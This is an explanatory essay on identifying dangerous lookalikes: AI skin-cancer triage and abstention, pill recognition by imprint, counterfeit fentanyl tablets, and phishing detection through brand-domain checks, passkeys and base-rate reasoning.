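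NICE allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence, and left its recommendations unchanged after a review in March 2026. By October, 18 hospital trusts in South East England were using DERM, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How many cases remain for a dermatologist

DERM in effect gives a final answer only when it labels a lesion benign, and it defers the rest. About 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for it, for example because of hair or location. If 1,000 lesions are referred and the 750 suitable ones have the same cancer rate as the whole group, the figures from DERM-005 imply that DERM would clear about 520, including three cancers. Those from DERM-003 imply 320, including two cancers. Its coverage is therefore 32% to 52% of all referrals, and dermatologists still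 have to assess the rest.

A second reader can catch some of the cancers that DERM misses, but also keeps many more patients on the urgent pathway. At two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40 to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge. NICE's external assessors estimate that review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 1,000 eligible lesions, 60 of them cancers, that would mean finding about two more cancers. If DERM had the specificity reported in DERM-005 and reviewers overturned its discharges at the same rate as at the two trusts, about 280 to 350 more patients would stay on the urgent pathway, or more than 150 for each additional cancer found. This calculation combines separate studies, so it is only a rough guide.

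Some researchers have tested more general forms of abstention on skin images. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) accepts a prediction only if its entropy is below one threshold and its top probability is at or above another, and refers the rest to dermatologists. One correctly identified melanoma had a top probability of 94.1% and an entropy of 0.254. As with the mushroom that had a 4% chance of being deadly, any thresholds that accept this prediction would also accept "mole" for a lesion with a 96% chance of being a mole and a 4% chance of being a melanoma. Many doctors would want to biopsy that lesion.

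*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) uses conformal prediction sets with 80% coverage, and most of the sets contained one or two diagnoses. Melanoma would need much higher coverage, which would include melanoma in more sets and send more patients to a dermatologist.

In the German study, dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The expert panel disagreed with 33% of all their diagnoses, but with only 23% of those rated 4 or 5. Keeping only those confident diagnoses would therefore cut the error rate by about a third, but leave 51% of the lesions without a diagnosis. Even among diagnoses rated 5, the panel disagreed with 18%.

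Evidence that AI helps dermatologists in practice is still limited. Of the 11 studies in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, five measured the performance of an AI system and only one measured the performance of dermatologists assisted by AI. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a trial at 29 German centres in which AI assistance improved recognition of melanoma, but by less than earlier tests on stored images had suggested.

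### Phone pictures and chatbots

A person who photographs a mole at home usually has no dermatoscope, and the picture may be blurred or badly lit. *From ABCD to AI*, which compares chatbots on melanoma, warns that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% on stored images often have difficulty reaching 80% when ordinary people use them. The sensitivity of older apps ranged from 0 to 97% in a 2020 review listed in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*

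General chatbots may also fail to use information that is visible in the picture, as LLaVA did when Yu and colleagues tested it on skin conditions. But LLaVA is an old model and the test covered many conditions besides melanoma, so the result is a poor guide to how well current chatbots recognize melanoma.

A specialized system may work without a dermoscopic lens. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that DERM Zero had received certification for use on a standard smartphone. Accuracy measured on dermoscopic images may not hold for ordinary photographs, which can lack features that the lens reveals.

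### Darker skin and rare melanomas

Melanoma is much less common in people with dark skin, so even large studies include few cases among them. Researchers often classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I, which always burns in the sun, to type VI, which never burns. Only 18 of the 1,005 people in the DermaSensor trial had type VI skin. Participants with types IV to VI had 12 melanomas and highly atypical moles in total, of which the device flagged 10 and the doctors flagged 8. A difference of two lesions is too small to show that the device is better.

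The evidence for DERM has the same weakness. One of the two studies in the table included no people with black skin, and in the other, 1% of participants had black skin. NICE's assessors found that DERM had missed no cancers in newer company data on people with brown or black skin. But if those data included 30 cancers, for example, zero misses would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%. NICE therefore recommends that a healthcare professional review every case in people with brown or black skin.

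Doctors also diagnose skin lesions less accurately in these groups, according to Skin Analytics. The company told NICE that a third of high-risk cancers go to routine waiting lists by mistake, and that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more often on those lists. It said patients there may wait up to 12 months. A system that abstained for everyone with dark skin could worsen these delays if it did not promptly refer them to a specialist.

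Both systems exclude lesions on the palms and soles, which make up a larger share of suspicious lesions in people with dark skin. This exclusion is a form of abstention before the device examines the lesion, and it is safe only if the doctor remembers it and refers the patient anyway. DermaSensor's developers also did not test it on rare skin cancers, and its training data contained no Spitz naevi, harmless moles that can closely resemble melanoma even under a microscope.

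### Why a biopsy makes a low threshold useful

Suppose that a biopsy does 1 unit of harm, counting money, pain and scarring, that leaving a melanoma in place does 200 units, and that pathologists always give the right answer. A biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma is above 0.5%. At a chance of 2%, doctors would biopsy 50 lesions for each melanoma found, doing 50 units of harm to prevent 200.

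A forager without a laboratory could not use the same threshold. A mushroom classifier with DermaSensor's overall sensitivity and specificity would reject 79% of the edible mushrooms, and the forager could not tell which of the rejected ones were edible. The accepted mushrooms would still be unsafe to eat, because at the trial's base rate 3.4% of them would be deadly, more than 30 times the limit of about 1 in 1,000 used earlier for the forager.

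Both kinds of mistake are easier to correct for a patient than for a forager, who can't undo eating a death cap by checking the mushroom again. A biopsy can show that a flagged lesion is harmless. If the device wrongly clears a cancer, the patient can return when the lesion changes, although the delay may allow the cancer to spread.

### Excess biopsies and overdiagnosis

The threshold can still be too low. MelaFind, an earlier device for dermatologists, had a specificity of 10%, meaning it flagged nine in ten harmless lesions. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that the manufacturer discontinued it because it led to unnecessary biopsies and had little clinical use. A device that flags so many harmless lesions rarely changes what a doctor would do.

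Unnecessary biopsies leave scars, cause anxiety and take up appointments that other patients need. They are common even without a device. In the German study, dermatologists had suspected melanoma in 168 of the 792 lesions where the expert panel ruled it out.

A more serious harm is overdiagnosis, the diagnosis of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Some overdiagnosed lesions are cancers that grow very slowly or not at all. Others are moles that a pathologist has mistaken for melanoma, and the risk of such mistakes grows with the number of biopsies. In Elmore's study, pathologists put 2.5% of their readings of the mildest class of mole into class III or above, and 0.4% into the two classes of invasive melanoma. At those rates, 1,000 extra biopsies of harmless moles would lead to about 25 diagnoses that call for a second, wider excision, four of them for invasive melanoma. These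 rates come from only 25 slides in a test that contained unusually many melanomas, so the true numbers in practice may be lower.

Patients can't easily discover that a harmless lesion was misdiagnosed as melanoma, because they stay well after the operation and the treatment appears to have worked. If the hospital then adds the image to a training set as a melanoma, the next classifier will learn to flag similar lesions, and these false positives will be scored as correct whenever the test labels contain the same mistake.

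## Pills and phishing pages

Unlike mushrooms and moles, most tablets and web pages carry an identifier that a system can look up. Tablets have an imprint, which is a code of letters and numbers on the surface, and web pages have a domain name, such as examplebank.com. A system that can read the identifier doesn't have to distinguish similar white tablets or login pages by appearance. Domain names are more trustworthy than imprints because each has only one registered owner at a time, while anyone with a pill press can copy an imprint.

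### Looking up an imprint

Colour and shape rule out surprisingly few pills. Of the 432,734 pharmacy images described in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 42.1% show white pills and 49.6% show round ones. If colour and shape were independent, about one image in five would show a white, round pill.

Imprints vary much more. Three characters chosen from 26 letters and ten digits allow 36³ = 46,656 codes. US rules require most tablets and capsules to carry a code that, together with size, shape and colour, identifies the product and its maker.

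A careful system would read the tablet's imprint, find every product with that code, and check the result by comparing the tablet's colour, shape and size with those listed for each product. It would name a product only if everything matched.

This order also makes many errors detectable. Suppose 4,900 of the 46,656 codes are in use and the system misreads a character at random. The wrong code belongs to a real product only about one time in ten. The other nine times, the search finds nothing and the system can request a better picture. A classifier that only compares appearance always finds a most similar pill. Real misreadings are more dangerous than random ones, though, because manufacturers often give related products similar codes. One wrong digit may lead to another strength of the same drug, in a tablet of the same colour and shape.

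### One reference picture per side

Early pill-recognition systems mostly relied on appearance. *ePillID Dataset* (Usuyama, Larios Delgado and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of 4,902 pill types. The front and back of each type are separate classes, which gives 9,804 classes, and most have only one picture, taken by professionals under controlled lighting. Only 960 types have ordinary photographs with varied lighting and backgrounds. The researchers tested their models on ordinary photographs of types the models had seen only in professional pictures.

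With so few pictures per class, ordinary classification did badly. Metric learning, which trains embeddings with contrastive losses and hard negatives, worked much better. The system identifies a new pill by comparing the pill's embedding with those of all the reference pictures. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet-152.

| Training method | Input | Correct pill type ranked first |
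|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Both sides | 52% |
| Metric learning | One side | 76% |
| Metric learning | Both sides | 92% |

Turning the pill over cut the error rate from 24% to 8%, because the mark that distinguishes it from its lookalikes is often on only one side. This is like photographing the base of a mushroom's stem, but takes less effort.

Some of the remaining errors involved pills whose imprints differed by a single character. All four models that Usuyama and colleagues compared in detail failed on one such pair. The researchers planned to add optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, but expected the OCR systems of the time to struggle with faint lettering on curved or shiny surfaces.

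The best model scored 96% on a measure of how well it ranked the candidates for each pill, but only 81% on a stricter measure that also requires confidence scores to be comparable between pills. If the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a single threshold, it might therefore accept some wrong answers while rejecting many right ones.

### Pill recognition in 2026

Newer systems can find and name several pills in one picture, but their accuracy depends heavily on which pills the test includes. Chu, Hirani and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of medication images with instance segmentation masks*, photographed pills in a weekly pill organizer, where they overlap or lie partly behind compartment walls. With three pill types, the detectors' average precision, a score that combines finding every pill with naming it correctly, reached 99.5%. With 32 types, including several small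 white tablets with almost identical shapes, it fell to 80.1%. The larger set also had more crowded pictures and far fewer examples of some types, so lookalikes account for only part of the drop.

The angle of the photograph mattered even among the three types. Two of them are easy to tell apart from above but look very similar from the side, and most of the errors involved this pair.

Chu and colleagues also tested how well a detector could learn to recognize new types of pill from a few examples. On pictures with overlapping pills, a detector first trained on their cluttered photographs classified 41% correctly after one example of each new type and 74% after ten. A detector first trained on tidy pictures of single pills got 13% and 56% right.

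*A lightweight hybrid deep learning framework for multi-pill detection* (Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) describes a system that combines a detector, a classifier and OCR to identify 400 pill types. The classifier alone was 99.6% accurate. The complete system ranked the right type first for 89.8% of test pictures and in its top five for 99.5%. When the first choice was wrong, the right type was therefore still in the top five about 95% of the time, and a reliable reading of the imprint could have corrected many of these errors.

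The system uses the type predicted from a pill's appearance to retrieve the drug's record, and treats the imprint only as an additional check. For lookalike pills, it seems safer to retrieve the record by imprint and then check the appearance. The test included only pill types from the training set, so it does not show whether the system would recognize that a pill was unfamiliar.

### Worn and misread imprints

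An imprint is useful only if the system reads every character correctly. Sachin and Karthikeyan give the example of a pill marked "Z11". One OCR program read it correctly, a second read it as "211", and a third produced no valid reading. The third result is less harmful than the second because it can't lead to the wrong drug.

Small error rates per character add up. Sachin and Karthikeyan cite a system for medicine packaging that reads 97.1% of characters correctly. If errors were independent, it would read a five-character code without a mistake about 86% of the time (0.971⁵). Worn tablets would probably be harder to read, and the researchers report that confidence falls when an imprint is faded or partly hidden.

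General chatbots have had the same difficulty. In *Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images*, versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 identified 22 of 25 medicines. They misread the imprints on the same three pills on every test date, so asking again would not have revealed the mistakes. These models are long out of date, and with only 25 pills, the true error rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 31%.

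Systems that read the prescription instead of the pill have a related problem, because a language model can add a drug that the document does not mention. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications* (2026) uses a safeguard that keeps a medicine only if the OCR text supports it. This blocks invented drugs but not ones that the OCR misread. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) argue that inventing a drug and misreading a legible dose carry very different risks, so they score models on four separate measures instead of one average. On real handwritten prescriptions, no leading model was best on all four.

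When a system cannot read a pill's imprint, it should not identify the pill by its colour and shape instead. It can ask for a picture of the other side, or one lit from a low angle so that shallow lettering casts a shadow. If that fails, a pharmacist may be able to identify the pill from its container or the patient's records. Some pills, including many dietary supplements and medicines sold in other countries, have no imprint, and a failed search gives little information about what they contain.

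### Mix-ups of names and packages

Mix-ups also happen with drugs other than loose pills. In 2006, three premature babies died at a hospital in Indianapolis after staff gave them heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 1,000 times the intended concentration. The adult and infant vials were similar in size and both had blue labels. In 2017, a patient in Nashville died after a nurse looking for the sedative Versed typed "VE" into a drug cabinet's computer and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles.

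Medication errors cause an estimated 7,000 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to *Code-Based Versus AutoML Methods for Pill Recognition in Clinical Settings*. That total includes errors in prescribing and dosing, so only some of the deaths involve lookalikes.

Hospitals and manufacturers can make drugs easier to tell apart instead of improving the people or machines that identify them. One method, tall man lettering, capitalizes the part of a drug's name that differs from a similar name. Hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, becomes hydrALAZINE, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, becomes hydrOXYzine. The evidence that this prevents errors is weak. Zhong, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) examined nine years of data from 42 US children's hospitals and found no measurable reduction in potential mix-ups after the change.

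The evidence for barcodes is better. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the doctor's order. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010) observed this at a Boston hospital, where errors other than wrong timing occurred in 11.5% of drug administrations on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. The different results make sense, because capital letters only make two names easier to distinguish, while a scanner compares codes exactly, without anyone having to notice a difference. But a barcode can't help if staff skip the scan, and it is usually on the package, so it is lost once someone puts the tablets in a pill organizer.

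How well a system recognizes a package can also depend on which side is photographed. *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification* describes a 2020 study in which a system recognized 96.26% of blister packs from the back but confused similar packs when given images of the front.

### Checking a pharmacist's work

Pharmacies can also use pill recognition to check that a bottle contains the drug on its label. This is much easier than identifying an unknown pill, because the system only compares the contents with one expected product. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* tested a display that shows separately whether the imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet) match. A pharmacist can then see when only the imprint differs, which a single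 similarity score could hide.

Dispensing error rates can exceed 1%, and recent checking models are more than 98% accurate, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. Suppose that 1% of bottles contain the wrong drug, and that a checker flags 98% of those and 2% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 bottles, it flags 98 wrong ones and 198 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. That false alarm rate is probably acceptable, because a pharmacist can recheck a bottle in seconds. The checker also reduces undetected errors from 100 to two, provided the pharmacist takes every alarm seriously.

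### Counterfeits with the right imprint

An exact match to an identifier, such as the stamp on a pill, means little if someone has copied it. Many counterfeit tablets in the United States imitate the prescription opioid oxycodone, including its "M30" stamp, but contain fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. The Drug Enforcement Administration says it can be nearly impossible to tell a real pill from a counterfeit. Its *Counterfeit Pills Fact Sheet* (2026) shows genuine and counterfeit M30 tablets side by side and tells readers never to trust their own eyes.

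Suppose that 99% of genuine tablets and 95% of counterfeits have a perfect imprint, and that half of the tablets from an illegal seller are counterfeit. If a tablet's imprint is perfect, the chance that it is counterfeit is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) = 49%,

compared with 50% before anyone looked. A flawed imprint would raise the chance to 83%. So a photograph can give a buyer a reason to reject a tablet, but almost no reason to trust one. An app that read "M30" perfectly and answered "oxycodone, 30 mg" could be more dangerous than one that failed to read it.

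The source of a pill is much stronger evidence than its appearance. A pill from a licensed pharmacy is very unlikely to be counterfeit, although it may look the same as one sold through social media. An identification app that receives only a photograph lacks this information, so it should prompt the user for the pill's source before identifying the drug.

The DEA seized more than 47 million fentanyl pills in 2025. Its *One Pill Can Kill* page lists another 24.8 million for 2026 up to 5 October, a pace of about 33 million a year. Seizures of fentanyl powder reached 11,900 pounds over the same months, already more than the nearly 10,000 pounds seized in all of 2025. Seizures depend on where the police look, so they are an imperfect measure of what people buy.

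Data on deaths in the western states support the same conclusion. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, examined overdose deaths involving illegally made fentanyl. In the West, the share with evidence of counterfeit pills fell by 72.4% between early 2023 and late 2025, while the share with evidence of powder rose by 73.6%. Both shares were relatively stable in the other three regions. The shift does not make the supply safer, because powder is generally more potent than pills and has no imprint to examine.

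The pills have become weaker on average. DEA (2025) reports that 29% of the fentanyl pills its laboratories analysed in fiscal year 2025 contained a potentially lethal dose, down from 76% two years earlier. DEA defines a potentially lethal dose as 2 milligrams. At the 29% rate, someone who took three pills from different batches would still have a 64% chance of taking at least one with such a dose.

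Only a chemical test can show what a tablet contains. A fentanyl test strip can detect fentanyl in a dissolved sample, but it doesn't measure the dose. DEA's *Public Safety Advisory* (2026) warns that dealers also mix fentanyl with the animal sedatives xylazine and medetomidine and with other synthetic opioids, such as nitazenes. Fentanyl strips detect none of these. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, found that the mixtures also differ between places and change over time. A laboratory can test for many substances at once, but it has to keep adding new ones. Fentanyl can be unevenly distributed in a tablet, so testing only a fragment can miss it. A negative strip therefore does not show that a pill is safe, and DEA advises taking only pills prescribed by a doctor and dispensed by a licensed pharmacy.

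### When resemblance is evidence of danger

On the web, a detector can treat a page's resemblance to another as evidence of phishing by also checking its address. A page that looks exactly like a bank's login page is harmless at the bank's own address and suspicious anywhere else. The detector needs both appearance and address, because the genuine page looks the same as the fake and almost all websites have addresses that don't belong to the bank.

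*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, describes the two steps of this method. The detector identifies the brand that the page presents itself as, then compares the page's domain with the brand's official ones. In symbols, it flags page *x* if there is a brand *b* for which

*s*(*x*, *b*) ≥ τ and domain(*x*) ∉ *D*(*b*),

where *s* is the similarity between the page and the brand, τ is a threshold and *D*(*b*) is the set of domains that belong to the brand. A better copy has a higher *s*, so it is easier to flag. This is the opposite of the situation with mushrooms, where a closer resemblance makes the dangerous species harder to detect.

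VisualPhishNet (2020) detected phishing pages by comparing a screenshot of the whole page with screenshots of 155 trusted websites. It used metric learning to give pages from the same website similar embeddings, even if their layouts differed. In Phishpedia (2021), one network located the logo on the page, and a second compared it with the stored logos of 181 brands. This made the result easier to explain, because the system could show the user the matching logo and the domain that brand uses.

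Shops display the logos of the companies whose products they sell, and news sites show logos in articles, so a logo on the wrong domain is not always a sign of fraud. PhishIntention (2022) therefore also checked whether the page asked for a password or led to a page that did. In a search for new phishing pages on the internet, it found 1,942 and raised 139 false alarms. The best earlier system found a similar number but raised 1,033 false alarms. The share of alarms that were correct rose from about 65% to 93%. Most of the improvement came from checking for password requests, rather than from measuring the page's resemblance to the brand more accurately.

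### Brands that are not on the list

A phishing detector that compares pages with a list of known brands has a gap like that of a mushroom classifier that doesn't include the death cap. If a local bank isn't on the list, the detector has nothing to compare a copy of the bank's login page with. It also flags the bank's genuine page when the list includes the bank but not the new domain that hosts the page.

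KnowPhish, a 2024 system, fills in the list automatically. According to the survey, it uses Wikidata, a public database, to find brands in industries that phishing often targets, then collects their logos, alternative names and domains. It also uses a language model to identify the brand from the page's text, which helps when there is no recognizable logo. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) describes another 2024 approach that relies less on a fixed list. Liu and colleagues used language models to recognize the brand and decide whether a page was collecting passwords, and gathered the addresses that the brand might use. A language model's memory is a less reliable source for a domain than an official record, so such a system should confirm the domain before it blocks a page.

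In *PhishDebate* (2025), several language-model agents examine different parts of a page. One looks for urgent or manipulative language and requests for sensitive information, while another compares brand names and logos with the web address. Separating these tasks helps detect lookalikes because the second agent can flag a mismatch between brand and domain even when the text is polite and well written, though the final decision must still give that mismatch enough weight.

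These comparisons need brand databases, searches or large models, which take time and money. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) argues that these requirements have made such detectors hard to deploy for large numbers of users in real time. It proposes a detector that encodes the page as a graph and needs no list of brands or other references. Without them, the detector can't make the exact comparison between a brand and its domain, so it has to judge a page by how it is built.

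Judging a page by its general appearance can count against small businesses. *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection* (2025) includes GPT-4o's assessment of a genuine website about 12-volt electrical equipment. GPT-4o correctly classified the page as benign, partly because the text was not urgent, but its assessment also included the observations that the domain did not belong to a widely recognized brand and that the amateurish design could indicate phishing. Neither an unfamiliar brand nor an amateurish design is good evidence of fraud, because most websites belong to no famous brand and a phishing page copied from a large bank may well look more professional than an honest shop's site.

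### Logins that check the domain

As with barcodes, changing the login can be more effective than improving the detector. A password manager stores each password with the domain it belongs to and offers to fill it in only there. If a user opens a perfect copy of examplebank.com at another address, the manager won't offer the password, because it checks the domain rather than the logo or layout.

The user can still type the password by hand, just as a nurse can skip the barcode scan. Passkeys remove that option because there is no password to type. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer that works only with the domain the user created it for, so another website cannot obtain a valid login by imitating the page. Detectors are still necessary because passkeys don't protect other information that people type into a page, such as card numbers, and many services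 still let users recover an account in less secure ways.

An exact check is also possible for email. A sender's displayed name can be anything, but a mail server can attach a digital signature that shows which domain takes responsibility for the message. The recipient's system can then look up the sender instead of judging the style of the message. The signature does not prove that the message is honest, because dishonest people can also register domains and sign their mail.

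### Genuine messages that look like phishing

Organizations can make this lookup useless by sending genuine messages from unexpected addresses. After a data breach in 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax put its advice for customers on a new domain, equifaxsecurity2017.com, instead of its main website. A software developer set up an imitation at securityequifax2017.com to show how confusing this was, and Equifax's support staff sent customers links to it. A brand-comparison detector without the new domain on its list would have flagged both the genuine page and the imitation.

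Payroll notices, delivery updates and security warnings are also easily mistaken for phishing. They often ask the recipient to act quickly, follow a link and log in, all requests that training courses teach employees to distrust. A filter that blocks such a message can cause harm if the recipient then misses a deadline or fails to secure an account.

NIST developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard it is for people to recognize a phishing email. Security Boulevard's *Using the NIST Phish Scale Framework to Detect and Fight Phishing Attacks* (2025) describes its two parts. One counts the visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes or an odd address. The other rates how well the message fits the recipient's work and circumstances. A fake invoice, for example, might be easy for a teacher to dismiss but very convincing to someone who pays invoices all day. Emails with few warning signs and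 a close fit are the hardest to detect.

NIST (2023) wrote its user guide for organizations that send simulated phishing emails to their own staff. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, argue that organizations should expect click rates to vary with the difficulty of the message. If 20% of employees click on one test email and 5% click on the next, they may have learned something, or the second email may have been easier to spot.

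The scale rates phishing messages, but an organization could apply the same idea to its genuine ones. Before sending a notice to all employees, it could count and remove the cues that would make a careful reader suspicious. Writing from the usual domain and asking people to log in through the normal website, without a link, would help both readers and the filter. Otherwise, employees who follow suspicious-looking links in genuine messages learn that the warning signs are often harmless.

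### Why most flagged messages can be genuine

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly genuine mail, because phishing is a small share of all messages. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is phishing, and that the detector catches 99% of phishing messages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 messages, 100 are phishing and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine messages. The chance that a flagged message is phishing is

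99 / (99 + 999) = 9%.

The detector is still very informative. A flagged message is 90 times as likely to be phishing as an average one, and only one of the 98,902 messages it lets through is phishing. But deleting every flagged message would destroy about ten genuine messages for each phishing message.

Catching all 100 phishing pages would raise the share only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, as the table shows for a detector that still catches 99%.

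| Genuine messages wrongly flagged | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Flagged messages that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

A lookup can provide part of that reduction. Suppose 900 of the 999 false alarms have valid signatures from domains the organization has verified, such as its bank and its payroll provider, and none of the phishing messages do. If the system releases those 900, 99 phishing messages and 99 genuine ones remain, so half of the flagged mail is phishing even though the content filter has not improved. The organization has to keep its list of domains short and current, because a criminal who gained control of a verified sender's account would get the same exemption.

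If a successful phishing message does 100 times as much harm as delaying a genuine one, holding a message for review is worthwhile whenever the chance of phishing is above about 1%. A 9% chance justifies a delay, but it doesn't justify deleting a message that might be a hospital appointment or a final notice. The system can hold the message, show the recipient the sender's verified domain, and suggest contacting the organization through an address or phone number the recipient already has.
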